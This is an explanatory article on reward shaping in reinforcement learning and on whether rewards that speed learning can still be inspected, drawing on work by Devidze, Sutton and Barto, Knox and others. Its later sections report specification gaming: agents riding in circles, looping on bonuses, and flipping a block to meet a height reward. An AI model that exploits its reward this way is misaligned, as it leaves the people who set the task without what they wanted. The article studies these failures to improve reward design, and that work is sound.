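# Reward shaping and reward legibility: whether rewards that teach well can also be inspected

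## Reward functions, shaping and what it means to read a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide the program while it learns. Legibility is how well a person who inspects a reward can tell which behaviour it rewards and which behaviour it will produce. Shaping affects legibility because each added reward is one more thing to inspect, and may change which behaviour the combined reward favours.

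### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the state, which is its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may be partly random, assigning a probability to each action. An episode is one full attempt at the task.

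A lock with ten positions and two buttons illustrates these terms. At each position, one button is right and the other is wrong. The agent can see its position but does not know in advance which button is right there. The right button moves it forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Pressing the right button at the tenth position opens the lock, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other press gives a reward of 0.

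Locks like this are a standard example in the field, but the details vary. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong press ends the episode. Yuan and Xie's lock in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) keeps the ten positions and the return to the start, but gives a reward of −1 for every move except the one that reaches the goal, which gets 0.

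What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, and not the next reward alone. Usually later rewards count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9. An agent that makes no mistakes opens the lock on its tenth press, so its return from the start is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. An agent that slips once, at the tenth position, has to start again and opens the lock on its twentieth press, for a return of about 0.14. If γ is 1, both agents earn 1, even though one is quicker. The reward rule is the same for both values of γ, so somebody who reads only the rule cannot tell whether speed counts.

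A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. For the policy that makes no mistakes on the lock, with γ at 0.9, the value is 1 at the tenth position, 0.9 at the ninth, and so on down to 0.39 at the first. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. Many learning methods estimate values from experience, so they can credit an action for moving the agent to a higher-value state before any reward arrives.

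The same vocabulary covers language models. In Yuan and Xie's account, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) written so far, and the action is the next token. Training often subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from a reference model, with a weight β that the designer sets. Such training maximises the reward minus the weighted penalty, so the reward alone does not fully describe what the model learned to do.

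Yuan and Xie also trained two small neural networks on their lock, using the same algorithm and the same reward. One network received the current position as its input, and the other received the list of all its past presses. The first settled on the correct sequence within 30,000 steps, while the second had not reached the goal after 800,000. Yuan and Xie remark that this gap is no surprise, since the first network has only ten inputs to tell apart and the second has a vast number of possible histories. Learnability, or how little experience a given learner needs to reach good behaviour under a reward, therefore depends on the learner as well as the reward.

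### Sparse and dense, task and shaping

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. Examples are the reward on the ten-position lock and a chess reward given only for winning. A dense reward gives a signal at most steps or rewards partial success. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), explains why sparse rewards are harder to learn from. A learning algorithm makes actions more likely when they led to high reward. Until the agent happens to reach some reward, the algorithm has no signal to learn from, and the agent keeps acting at random. When a reward does arrive after a long run of actions, it is hard to work out which of them led to it.

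Frequent rewards help a learner only if they are informative, meaning that the rewards of the next few steps already favour the actions that are best in the long run. Yuan and Xie's version of the lock gives a reward at nearly every step, but for most of the way that reward is −1 whichever button the agent presses, so it is dense but almost uninformative.

The task reward specifies what the designer wants the agent to achieve, and a shaping reward is extra reward added to guide learning. If R is the task reward and F the shaping reward, the agent learns from R + F. On the lock, the reward of 1 for opening it is the task reward. A small extra reward for each forward move would be shaping, because nobody wants the forward moves for their own sake. Devidze similarly distinguishes the "original" reward that comes with the environment from a "designed" reward that a teacher provides instead. Unlike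 a shaping reward, a designed reward may replace the original entirely rather than add to it.

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (Fernandez, 2020) traces its first use to "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A trainer shapes a behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. A rat might first get food for turning towards a lever, and eventually only for pressing it.

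A task reward can be dense without any shaping. For example, a controller that has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart might earn 1 for every step that the pole stays up, or it might instead lose 1 once, when the pole falls. Both are task rewards with no shaping, but the first is dense and the second is sparse.

Task reward and shaping can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the agent receives a single number and the designer may never have written the two parts down separately. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed papers on driving agents and asked their authors how they had chosen their rewards. All eight sets of authors who answered had started from a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A weight chosen this way reflects what worked with one learner in one simulator, and may not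 reflect how much the designer cares about the quantity it multiplies.

When designers cannot write a rule for what they want, they can train a neural network, called a reward model, to produce the reward, often using human judgements. Where answers can be checked, as in much of mathematics and programming, a verifier (a program or a model) checks whether a result earns the reward. Researchers working on language models also distinguish outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, from process rewards, which score the intermediate steps.

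### Three senses of legibility

People mean different things by a readable reward. The simplest meaning is a rule that a person can read. "One for opening the lock, zero otherwise" is easy to read, a table with a separate number for every pair of state and action is hard to read, and a large reward model is barely readable at all. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, rewrite learned rewards as simpler but equivalent ones and then plot the result. In their tests, the rewritten rewards were often much easier to understand. Some of a reward's apparent complexity therefore comes from how it is expressed, since an equivalent reward can be far more readable.

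A reader can follow every line of a reward rule and still not know what its designer wanted. Legibility of intent depends on how much the reward reveals about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If an engineer writes a reward for a robot and tests it only on grass and gravel, the value it gives for driving through water is poor evidence of the engineer's preferences about water. Shaping makes intent harder to infer, because someone who finds a bonus for forward moves in the lock's reward has to guess whether moving forward is part of the goal or just an aid to reaching it.

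In the most demanding sense, reading a reward means predicting from it what a trained agent will do. Devidze repeats a textbook case in which a robot earns reward for collecting rubbish and might learn to make more rubbish to collect. The rule and its intent are easy to understand, but the behaviour could still surprise a reader. This is partly because behaviour also depends on things outside the rule, such as the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode, which published work often leaves out. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the other nine, the reviewers had to write to the authors.

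Conversely, a tester may be able to forecast behaviour under a reward that nobody can read, by training agents on it and watching them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes one technique of this kind, the ablation study, in which developers remove parts of a reward and observe how the policy changes. This can show that one term has an outsized effect on the policy, whether or not anyone had noticed this when reading the reward.

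Definitions in the literature tend to combine different senses of legibility. Devidze's "interpretability" covers how easily people can understand a reward and diagnose problems with it, and whether it fits their intuitive idea of the task. That is reasonable for a designer who wants all of these, but it makes claims about a trade-off hard to test. The rule that defines a reward might become harder to read while its intent stays perfectly clear, and whether that counts as a loss of legibility depends on the reader.

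### Who reads rewards, and why

Developers read reward functions most, usually because an agent has failed to learn or has learned something odd. They often work for someone else. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied 11 practitioners who had to choose between reward functions to satisfy another person's preferences, as an engineer might for an expert in the field where the agent will work. The study used Hungry-Thirsty, a small domain where earlier research had found that practitioners struggle to design rewards. Devidze writes that instructors who work with educational games or training simulations can also use a readable reward to find out where a student is having difficulty, and that a structured reward is easier to check for tampering by an attacker.

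Internal and external evaluators worry instead that the reward does not capture what people want. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that learned rewards need auditing because current methods of learning them may get people's preferences wrong. They examined some learned rewards and often found surprising computations that relied on accidental features of the environment. Such a reward can score well in testing and then fail when those features change.

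Regulators mostly see documents. Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system to state "what the system is designed to optimise for". For a system trained by reinforcement learning, a serious answer has to include some information about the reward. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models have also had to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025. It must include details of the development process, and providers must give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models.

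A developer who cannot make sense of a reward can change it and train again. A regulator working from a file usually cannot, and has to rely much more on the written reward and its explanation. The same reward could therefore be legible enough for a developer but not for a regulator.

### Where the views divide

Researchers hold four views on whether a reward that teaches well can also be legible. The first is that there is a trade-off between the two, because the detail that speeds up learning makes a reward hard to read. The second is that a reward should specify only the outcome, and that help with learning should come from elsewhere. The third is that designers can add guidance without changing the goal if the shaping takes a particular mathematical form (potential-based shaping). The fourth is that a dense reward can be readable if it has structure. The disagreement depends largely on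 whether agents exploit dense rewards more than sparse ones, whether language models that have already learned a great deal still need dense rewards, and how much inspecting a reward can reveal.

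## The view that rewards that teach quickly are harder to read

People who think the trade-off is real point out that a reward given only for success takes one sentence to state, but an agent may need an enormous amount of experience before it earns that reward. Adding guidance reduces the experience needed, usually by assigning numbers to many more situations, and a reader then has to check each number. Devidze writes of an "inherent trade-off between simplicity and the need for detailed feedback", and has tried to measure it.

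### The cost of blind search

The ten-position lock shows how fast the cost can grow. An agent that has never earned a reward has no reason to prefer either button, so suppose it presses at random. Let E(n) be the average number of presses it takes to open a lock with n positions. The agent needs E(n − 1) presses to get to the last position, and then makes one more. Half the time that press is right. Otherwise the agent is back at the start with E(n) presses still ahead of it. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + E(n)/2, which works out as

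E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

That is 2,046 presses for a lock with ten positions and 2,097,150 for one with twenty, about a thousand times as many.

Suppose the designer also gives a small reward for each correct press. The agent can then learn which button is right at any position from a single press. In the worst case, its first guess is wrong at every position. A wrong guess at position k adds k presses, counting the wrong press itself and the k − 1 needed to get back. Over ten positions these add up to 55, and the ten correct presses that move the agent forward bring the total to 65. For twenty positions, the worst case is 230 presses.

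This comparison overstates the benefit of shaping, because the 2,046 presses are partly due to random pressing. The agent can see its position, so it could notice which presses send it back to the start. If it looks for positions it has not visited and never repeats a press that sent it back, it also needs at most 65 presses with the task reward alone.

Devidze proves something similar for a chain of states. The agent starts partway along, with the reward n₁ steps to its right and n₂ useless states to its left. Without help, a simplified learner needs at least 2^(n₁−1) steps on average to learn the best policy. With a bonus for visiting states it has rarely seen, it needs n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2). If n₁ is 20 and n₂ is 40, the bonus cuts the number of steps from at least 524,288 to 1,240. An agent that also learns its own shaping reward from the task rewards it has collected needs at most 62. But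 the learned shaping reward doesn't help without the bonus, because the agent has nothing to learn it from until it first reaches the goal.

So how much a sparse reward slows learning depends on both the reward and how the agent explores. Defenders of the trade-off can reply that better exploration helps only up to a point. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that even the best general-purpose exploration strategy must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. That is easy with ten positions, but many real tasks have far too many states. They also observe that much applied work uses no dedicated exploration strategy and instead puts the designer's knowledge into the reward.

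### Limited learners

Singh, Lewis and Barto made a more general argument in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separate the designer's goal, expressed as a fitness score for the agent's whole lifetime, from the reward that the agent learns from. The best reward is the one that leads a given learner in a given environment to the highest fitness. A learner with unlimited time and computation could use the fitness score as its reward. Real learners have short lives and look only so far ahead, and a different reward may compensate for these limits.

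Their example is the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, which the study of 11 practitioners later borrowed. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Singh, Lewis and Barto searched through rewards that assign one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best reward they found gave a lower value to being hungry and thirsty than to being only hungry, even though fitness does not count thirst.

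A penalty for thirst might help the agent learn faster because drinking ends the penalty immediately. Without it, an agent that earns reward only when it is not hungry has to go to the water, drink, cross the grid and eat before the trip to the water leads to any reward.

The winning reward obscures the designer's intent, because someone who reads it would naturally conclude that the designer minds thirst. A reader also can't check the size of the penalty against the goal, because the best size depends on the learner. An agent with a longer life or more foresight might do better with a smaller penalty, or none. But the argument shows only that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the goal. It doesn't show that such a reward has to be long or obscure, and this one consists of four numbers.

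### How much shaping can save

Gupta and colleagues set out to prove that shaping reduces the experience a learner needs. In their setting, the designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ of every state's value, and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than β times the estimate. Their algorithm scales the agent's exploration bonuses by Ṽ, so that the agent explores unpromising states less. It also caps the agent's own value estimates at βṼ, so that the agent corrects overestimates of bad regions sooner.

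The cap lets the agent ignore parts of the environment. If an action looks clearly worse than the best available one, even on the most optimistic reading of the estimate, the agent soon stops choosing it. It then also stops exploring any state it can reach only through such actions. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a decent estimate may rule out the whole half that leads away from the goal.

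Their theorem concerns regret, which is the total return the agent loses over T episodes compared with an agent that behaves optimally from the beginning. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of the bound is

H · β · Ṽmax · √(N · A · T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽmax is the largest estimate, A is the number of actions and N is the number of states that the estimate cannot rule out. The standard bound without shaping has every state in place of N, and a second factor of H in place of βṼmax. That second change can matter a great deal. If a task pays 1 for success and the estimates never overshoot, βṼmax is at most β, which might be 1.5 where H is 100.

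This is an upper bound, so it guarantees that the shaped learner does at least this well but doesn't prove that an unshaped learner does worse. Gupta and colleagues rely on simulations in small mazes to show that, using imperfect estimates made by multiplying the true values by random errors. Shaping helped a lot in a double corridor, where only one arm leads to the goal. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration heads the same way and there is little to rule out. The lock resembles the single corridor. Their unshaped baseline explores systematically, and a systematic explorer can open the lock about as fast as a shaped one.

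In this method the designer's estimate, Ṽ, affects only the agent's exploration bonuses and the cap on its values, so someone who inspects the reward sees the same task reward they would have seen without shaping. To understand the agent's early behaviour, they would also have to look at Ṽ, which has a separate number for every state. But Ṽ cannot change the goal, since the bonuses fade with experience and the agent still converges on the best policy for the task, provided β is large enough. The theorem is good evidence that detailed hints reduce the experience an agent needs, but only weak evidence that those hints have to be in the reward.

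### Explicable reward design

In 2021 Devidze and three co-authors introduced explicable reward design to study how much learning speed a designer must give up to keep a reward simple. Devidze's thesis shows the practical gap they had in mind. It compares six families of reward design and finds none that preserves the goal, speeds up learning and stays interpretable. Rewards for hand-picked subgoals, for example, are interpretable and helpful but can change the goal. Potential-based shaping preserves the goal and can be extremely helpful, but it assigns a number to nearly every state and action, which makes it hard to interpret.

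The method assumes a teacher who knows the task reward and the optimal policy and writes a new reward for the agent to learn from. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the task reward, a condition Devidze calls invariance. This is slightly weaker than policy invariance, which keeps the set of optimal policies the same. If two routes to a goal are equally short, the teacher may write a reward that favours one of them, but not a reward that favours a longer route.

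Sparseness is a proxy for readability. Besides the goal states, the teacher may choose at most B states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward.

Informativeness takes more work to define. Let Q_h(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the optimal policy for h more steps. The h-step optimality gap is the amount by which the best action beats a over that window:

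δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, best action) − Q_h(s, a)

At h = 0, the gap is only the difference in immediate reward. With no limit on h, it becomes δ_∞, the full long-run loss in reward from choosing a.

On the ten-position lock with γ at 0.9, a wrong press at the first position delays everything by one step and lowers the long-run return by about 0.04. But under the task reward, the gap at that position is zero for every h below 9, because neither button leads to reward within the window. An agent that looks four steps ahead can tell the buttons apart only at the last five positions.

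The informativeness score adds up how far the short-run gaps fall short of the long-run ones:

I(R) = −Σ max(0, δ_∞(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

The sum runs over all states, all suboptimal actions and a set of horizons h that the teacher chooses. The long-run gaps come from the task reward and the short-run gaps from the new reward. The best possible score is 0, which means that for every mistake, the short-run gap is at least as large as the long-run gap, even for a short-sighted agent.

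Potential-based shaping reaches that maximum if the teacher uses the true optimal values as the potential. On the lock, every correct press then earns 0, including the one that opens the lock, and a wrong press earns a penalty that rises from about 0.04 at the first position to 0.65 at the tenth. This is probably the strongest single example of the apparent trade-off, because an agent could learn the entire lock from immediate rewards, but a reader would see ten unequal penalties and nothing to show that the goal is to open the lock.

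The teacher then looks for the most informative reward that satisfies invariance and stays within the budget. Once the teacher has chosen which states may carry rewards, finding the best amounts is a standard optimisation problem (a concave objective with linear constraints). Choosing the states is much harder, because in a world with 48 candidates there are about 1.7 million ways to choose five.

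Devidze therefore uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with only the goal states, tries adding each candidate in turn, solves for the best reward each time, and keeps the state that raises the score most. It repeats this until it has used up the budget. Choosing five states out of 48 this way means solving 230 small problems. Devidze proves that, under some technical assumptions about the shape of a slightly modified score, the greedy choice achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible improvement. The teacher can also add a term that favours particular states, such as known subgoals.

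### The ROOM and LINEK experiments

ROOM is a grid of 49 cells. Walls divide it into four rooms joined by narrow doorways. The agent can move in four directions, and one move in ten goes astray. It earns a task reward of 10 for reaching the far corner and then moving right, and nothing for anything else. Devidze trained a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, on several designed rewards and averaged the results over 40 runs. Devidze judged the agent's performance by the task reward, whatever reward it had learned from. The table gives the number of training episodes the agent needed to reach 25%, 75% and 95% of the total expected reward.

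| Reward the agent learned from | States with a reward | 25% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made subgoals | 6 | 1,010 | never | never |
| Designed, with the same subgoals | 6 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Designed, B = 3 | 4 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| Designed, B = 5 | 6 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| Designed, every state allowed | 49 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Potential-based, true values | 49 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

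When the algorithm chooses which states to reward, learning gets faster as the number of rewarded states rises, as the trade-off predicts. The trade-off looks steeper in relative terms than in absolute terms. Rewarding five extra states saves about 19,700 episodes, or 96% of what the fastest reward saves, so a designer who can run a thousand episodes faces hardly any trade-off. But the potential-based reward is still 55 times faster than the five-state one, which would matter if each episode took a real robot a day.

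The hand-made reward shows that a simple reward can still teach badly. Devidze chose the four doorways and the centre of one room, and gave +1 for an optimal action there and −1 for any other. This looks sensible, but agents that learned from it never reached 75% of the expected reward. Devidze attributes this to "reward bugs", and some arithmetic suggests how one could arise. An agent that steps through a doorway, steps back and repeats earns 1 every two moves. With γ at 0.95, that is worth about 10.3 over a long episode, whereas reaching the goal gives 10 once and ends the episode.

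Devidze then kept the same states and let the optimiser set the amounts, subject to invariance. This fixed the failure, but learning was slow, taking 14,252 episodes. When the greedy algorithm also chose the states, it picked doorways and did far better, even with a budget of three. So in ROOM, the amounts mattered for keeping the goal intact, while learning speed depended heavily on the choice of states.

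The informativeness score predicts learning speed only roughly. Devidze also tried potential-based shaping with values calculated from the hand-made reward. This scored slightly worse than the five-state reward (−0.080 against −0.071), but the agent reached 95% in 146 episodes, compared with 822. The two rewards at the bottom of the table both have a perfect score of 0, yet the agent learns six times faster with one than with the other.

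In LINEK, an agent must pick up a key near one end of a line and carry it to a goal at the other. Because location is continuous, Devidze designed the rewards on a coarse version with 20 locations, each with or without the key, and then trained the agent on a version five times finer. Agents failed to learn from the task reward but learned from all the designed rewards, including one with a budget of five coarse states. That reward gave a large bonus for the "pick" action where the key lies, so a reader could see that the key matters. A small neural network given the exact location also learned from the designed rewards, though slightly less well. Devidze notes that the invariance guarantee may no longer hold for such a learner.

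### Rewards that change during training

The reward that best helps a beginner may be useless to an agent that has nearly mastered the task. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) therefore lets the teacher change the reward as the agent learns. The teacher scores a proposed reward by how much the agent's current policy would improve after an update on it. In its simplest form, the score is high when the reward singles out actions that are better than what the agent now tends to do, in states that both the agent and the teacher's policy visit often. The teacher maximises this score within structural limits that keep the reward simple, such as a tree structure or one number per region and action.

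For a very simple learner, which always takes the action with the highest current reward, the number of rounds needed provably grows only in proportion to the number of actions. In the worst case, the teacher's reward eliminates one bad action per round in each state. Devidze's thesis tested less artificial learners on versions of ROOM and LINEK. The adaptive rewards beat the fixed ones, and in ROOM the advantage was larger for a group of agents that started with different bad habits.

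Changing the reward during training makes it harder to inspect, even when each version is sparse. In these experiments the teacher could change the reward every five episodes, and the snapshots for ROOM run to episode 200,000, which allows for 40,000 different rewards. Each might be easy to read by itself, but nobody will read them all, and no single one explains what the agent learned. Less frequent changes may partly avoid this problem, since Devidze found that changing the reward only every 100 or 1,000 episodes left overall performance unaffected and made the results less variable.

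### Objections to the measurements

All of these designed rewards come from a teacher who has already solved the task. The potential-based reward in ROOM requires the true value of every cell, and explicable reward design requires the optimal policy and how much long-run reward each mistake loses. A designer who knew this could usually program the agent to follow the policy. Devidze accepts that potential-based shaping with true values makes learning trivial, and intends other uses, such as teaching people. Still, the drop from 20,570 episodes to 15 measures the benefit of having the complete solution. Most designers have only a partial idea of the solution, and these figures do not show how much readability they would have to give up to use it.

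Devidze's thesis also includes a method that needs no teacher. The agent learns its own shaping reward and combines it with an exploration bonus. This method beat the alternatives on a chain, ROOM and LINEK. But in LINEK the learned part of the reward was a neural network with 256 hidden units, and Devidze does not try to make it interpretable. That reward lacked both a teacher's knowledge and readability, which modestly supports the trade-off in practice, although this is only one method.

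A second problem is that nobody tested whether people can understand these rewards. Devidze calls sparseness a proxy for ease of interpretation and leaves studies with people to future work. Those studies would mainly test whether people learn faster from such rewards, not whether an inspector understands them.

Counting the states with a non-zero reward can also make a reward seem harder or easier to read than it is. A reward of −1 for every move, as in Yuan and Xie's lock, is non-zero almost everywhere but takes one line to write. The five-state reward in ROOM can contain up to 24 separate numbers, one for each action in six states. A reader can see where they are, but an optimiser sets the exact amounts, which depend on the horizons the teacher chose. The hand-made reward is the easiest of all to read, but a reader would probably have predicted the wrong behaviour from it.

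Finally, the measured trade-off does not prove that a reward that teaches quickly must be hard to read. The greedy algorithm may not find the best five states, so a better five-state reward for ROOM could exist. Density is unavoidable in one case, when the agent weighs only its immediate reward. Such an agent learns nothing in a state where every action gives zero reward, so it needs a nonzero reward wherever its choice matters.

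Looking one step ahead can be enough to change this. Suppose the ten-position lock still gives a reward of 1 for opening it, but now subtracts 0.75 for any press made at the first position. A wrong press at any position sends the agent to the first position, where its next press is penalized by 0.75, and a correct press never sends it there. An agent that considers each press together with the next one can therefore tell correct presses from wrong ones at all ten positions. With γ at 0.9, this reward gets a perfect informativeness score for every horizon of one step or more, as potential-based shaping does, but it uses two positions instead of ten and can still be stated in one sentence.

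## The view that a reward should state only the outcome

People who hold this view argue that a reward should specify what counts as success and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. They would object to the penalty for pressing at the first position, even though it takes only one sentence to state, because the designer wants an open lock and does not mind where the agent presses.

### What, not how

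Sutton and Barto (2018) give the best-known version of this advice in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They write that a designer should use the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should earn reward for winning but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If it earns reward for taking pieces, it might find a way to take them even if it loses the game.

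The computer scientist Brad Knox gives similar advice in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. He quotes another leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which recommends measuring "what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment" rather than how the designer thinks the agent should behave. Rewarding the rubbish-collecting robot for a clean floor, instead of for each piece it collects, would remove its incentive to make more rubbish.

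The advice allows dense task rewards. Sutton and Barto give the example of a walking robot that receives reward at every step in proportion to its forward motion.

Choosing the right outcome also takes some care. In one of their exercises, a robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. It never gets faster because, as on the lock without discounting, a slow success earns as much as a quick one. A reward of −1 for every step until it escapes would fix this.

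Knox also argues that outcome-only rewards are legible. With −1 per step and no discounting, the return is minus the number of steps taken. With 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. A reader can interpret either value without knowing anything about the learning algorithm. Knox recommends leaving out discounting wherever a task has natural episodes, partly because discounting makes returns harder to read.

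An outcome reward can be easy to read and still have the wrong amounts. Suppose a car earns 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The order is sensible, but a car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward favours driving over staying parked. A designer who wants that car to stay parked would have to make the crash penalty larger than 90 if the other rewards stay the same.

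### Where to put the guidance instead

Sutton and Barto suggest helping the agent learn by putting what the designer knows into its initial policy or initial value estimates.

A good initial policy helps because the agent reaches the reward sooner. On the ten-position lock, an agent that presses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten presses right. If its initial policy picks the right button 90% of the time, that chance is about 35%. A language model pretrained on a large amount of text starts reinforcement learning with a policy of this kind.

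Initial values can help even a designer who does not know which buttons are right. Suppose the designer knows that the lock has ten positions and γ is 0.9. The agent keeps a value estimate for each button at each position and always presses the button with the higher estimate. The designer initially sets both estimates at each position to that position's value under a policy that makes no mistakes. This value rises from 0.39 at the first position to 1 at the tenth.

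A correct press takes the agent to a position whose discounted value matches its estimate, so the estimate stays the same. A wrong press takes it back to the first position, where the value is low, so the agent lowers its estimate for that button and doesn't press it again at the position where it made the mistake. The agent makes at most one mistake at each position and needs at most 65 presses to open the lock. That is the same worst case as with a small reward for every correct press, but here the only reward is 1 for opening the lock.

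A bad guess could slow the agent's learning, and an agent that stops training early might still act on it. But the guess, like the value estimates that Gupta and colleagues use, is not part of the reward, so it does not change which behaviour earns the most.

### A bonus that keeps the lock shut

A bonus in the reward can change that. Suppose the designer pays 0.1 for each correct press, as well as 1 for opening the lock, and γ is 0.99. An agent that makes no mistakes collects ten bonuses and then the final reward:

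0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.956 + 0.914 ≈ 1.87

Now consider an agent that presses the right button nine times, deliberately presses the wrong one at the tenth position, and starts again. One round earns nine bonuses:

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁸) ≈ 0.86483

The next round begins ten presses later, so it is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90438, times as much. The one after that is worth 0.90438 times as much again, and so on. If the agent repeats this forever, its return is

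0.86483 / (1 − 0.90438) ≈ 9.04

The agent therefore earns almost five times as much reward by never opening the lock. Opening it ends the episode, so the agent gets no more bonuses, whereas going back to the start takes only one press without a bonus.

Whether the bonus causes this problem depends on the discount factor. The table shows both returns for a bonus of 0.1, along with the bonus above which looping gives the higher return.

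| γ | Return from opening | Return from looping | Looping is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.134 |
| 0.99 | 1.87 | 9.04 | 0.0113 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 90.04 | 0.0011 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bonus is harmless. But someone who reads "0.1 for each correct press and 1 for opening the lock" can fully understand the rule and still not know whether the best agent will open the lock, which also depends on γ.

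Knox describes the same mistake in a grid where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal. The best policy is then to keep approaching the goal without reaching it. Giving −1 for any move that isn't towards the goal, and 0 for moves that are, removes the incentive to loop. But that reward goes wrong if somebody moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which moves lead to it. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal avoids both problems.

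### Bicycles, boats and blocks

Four well-known cases of agents exploiting badly chosen rewards date from the late 1990s to 2017. The agents were simple by current standards, so the cases are mostly of historical interest, but they are still useful because the faulty reward in each is easy to identify.

The oldest example is a simulated bicycle at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. The agent first learned to balance, and its only reward was a penalty for falling. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

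Riding to a target a kilometre away was harder, so Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, added rewards to guide the agent. At one stage the agent earned reward for heading towards the target and lost nothing for heading away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the target.

A simulated soccer player from the same period earned reward for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping that was not potential-based.

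The other two cases appear in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark wrote about in 2016, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. They also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

In 2017 Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down.

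In the bicycle, soccer and boat cases, the designers rewarded something that usually helps, and the agent found a way to collect the reward without finishing the task. Rewarding only the outcome would have avoided that. The Lego case supports the outcome-only view less, because its reward, the height of the red block's bottom face, was an attempt to measure the outcome. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, a better reward would also require the red block to be the right way up and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to leave out, so a designer who rewards only the outcome still has to describe it properly.

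They also argue that mistakes like these matter more as learning algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole in a slightly wrong reward, and so may behave roughly as intended, while a stronger one finds it. A reward that has worked for years could therefore fail when somebody upgrades the algorithm.

### Testing rewards across learners

The classic cases don't show how often designers make such mistakes, so Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tried to find out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. All eight groups who described their design process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* had also used trial and error.

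A reward chosen this way may work well only with the algorithm and hyperparameters (settings such as the discount factor and learning rate) that the designer used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

They tested for it in the Hungry-Thirsty grid, where a reward consists of four numbers. They discarded obviously wrong combinations and kept 5,196. For each reward and each setting, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. They scored each agent on the task itself by counting all the training steps on which it was not hungry.

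They then ranked the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, tau was 0.07. If we ignore ties, a reward that beat another under the first setting also beat it under the second only about 54% of the time. Tau was 0.04 and 0.12 for the other two pairs of discount factors, and 0.11 between two learning rates.

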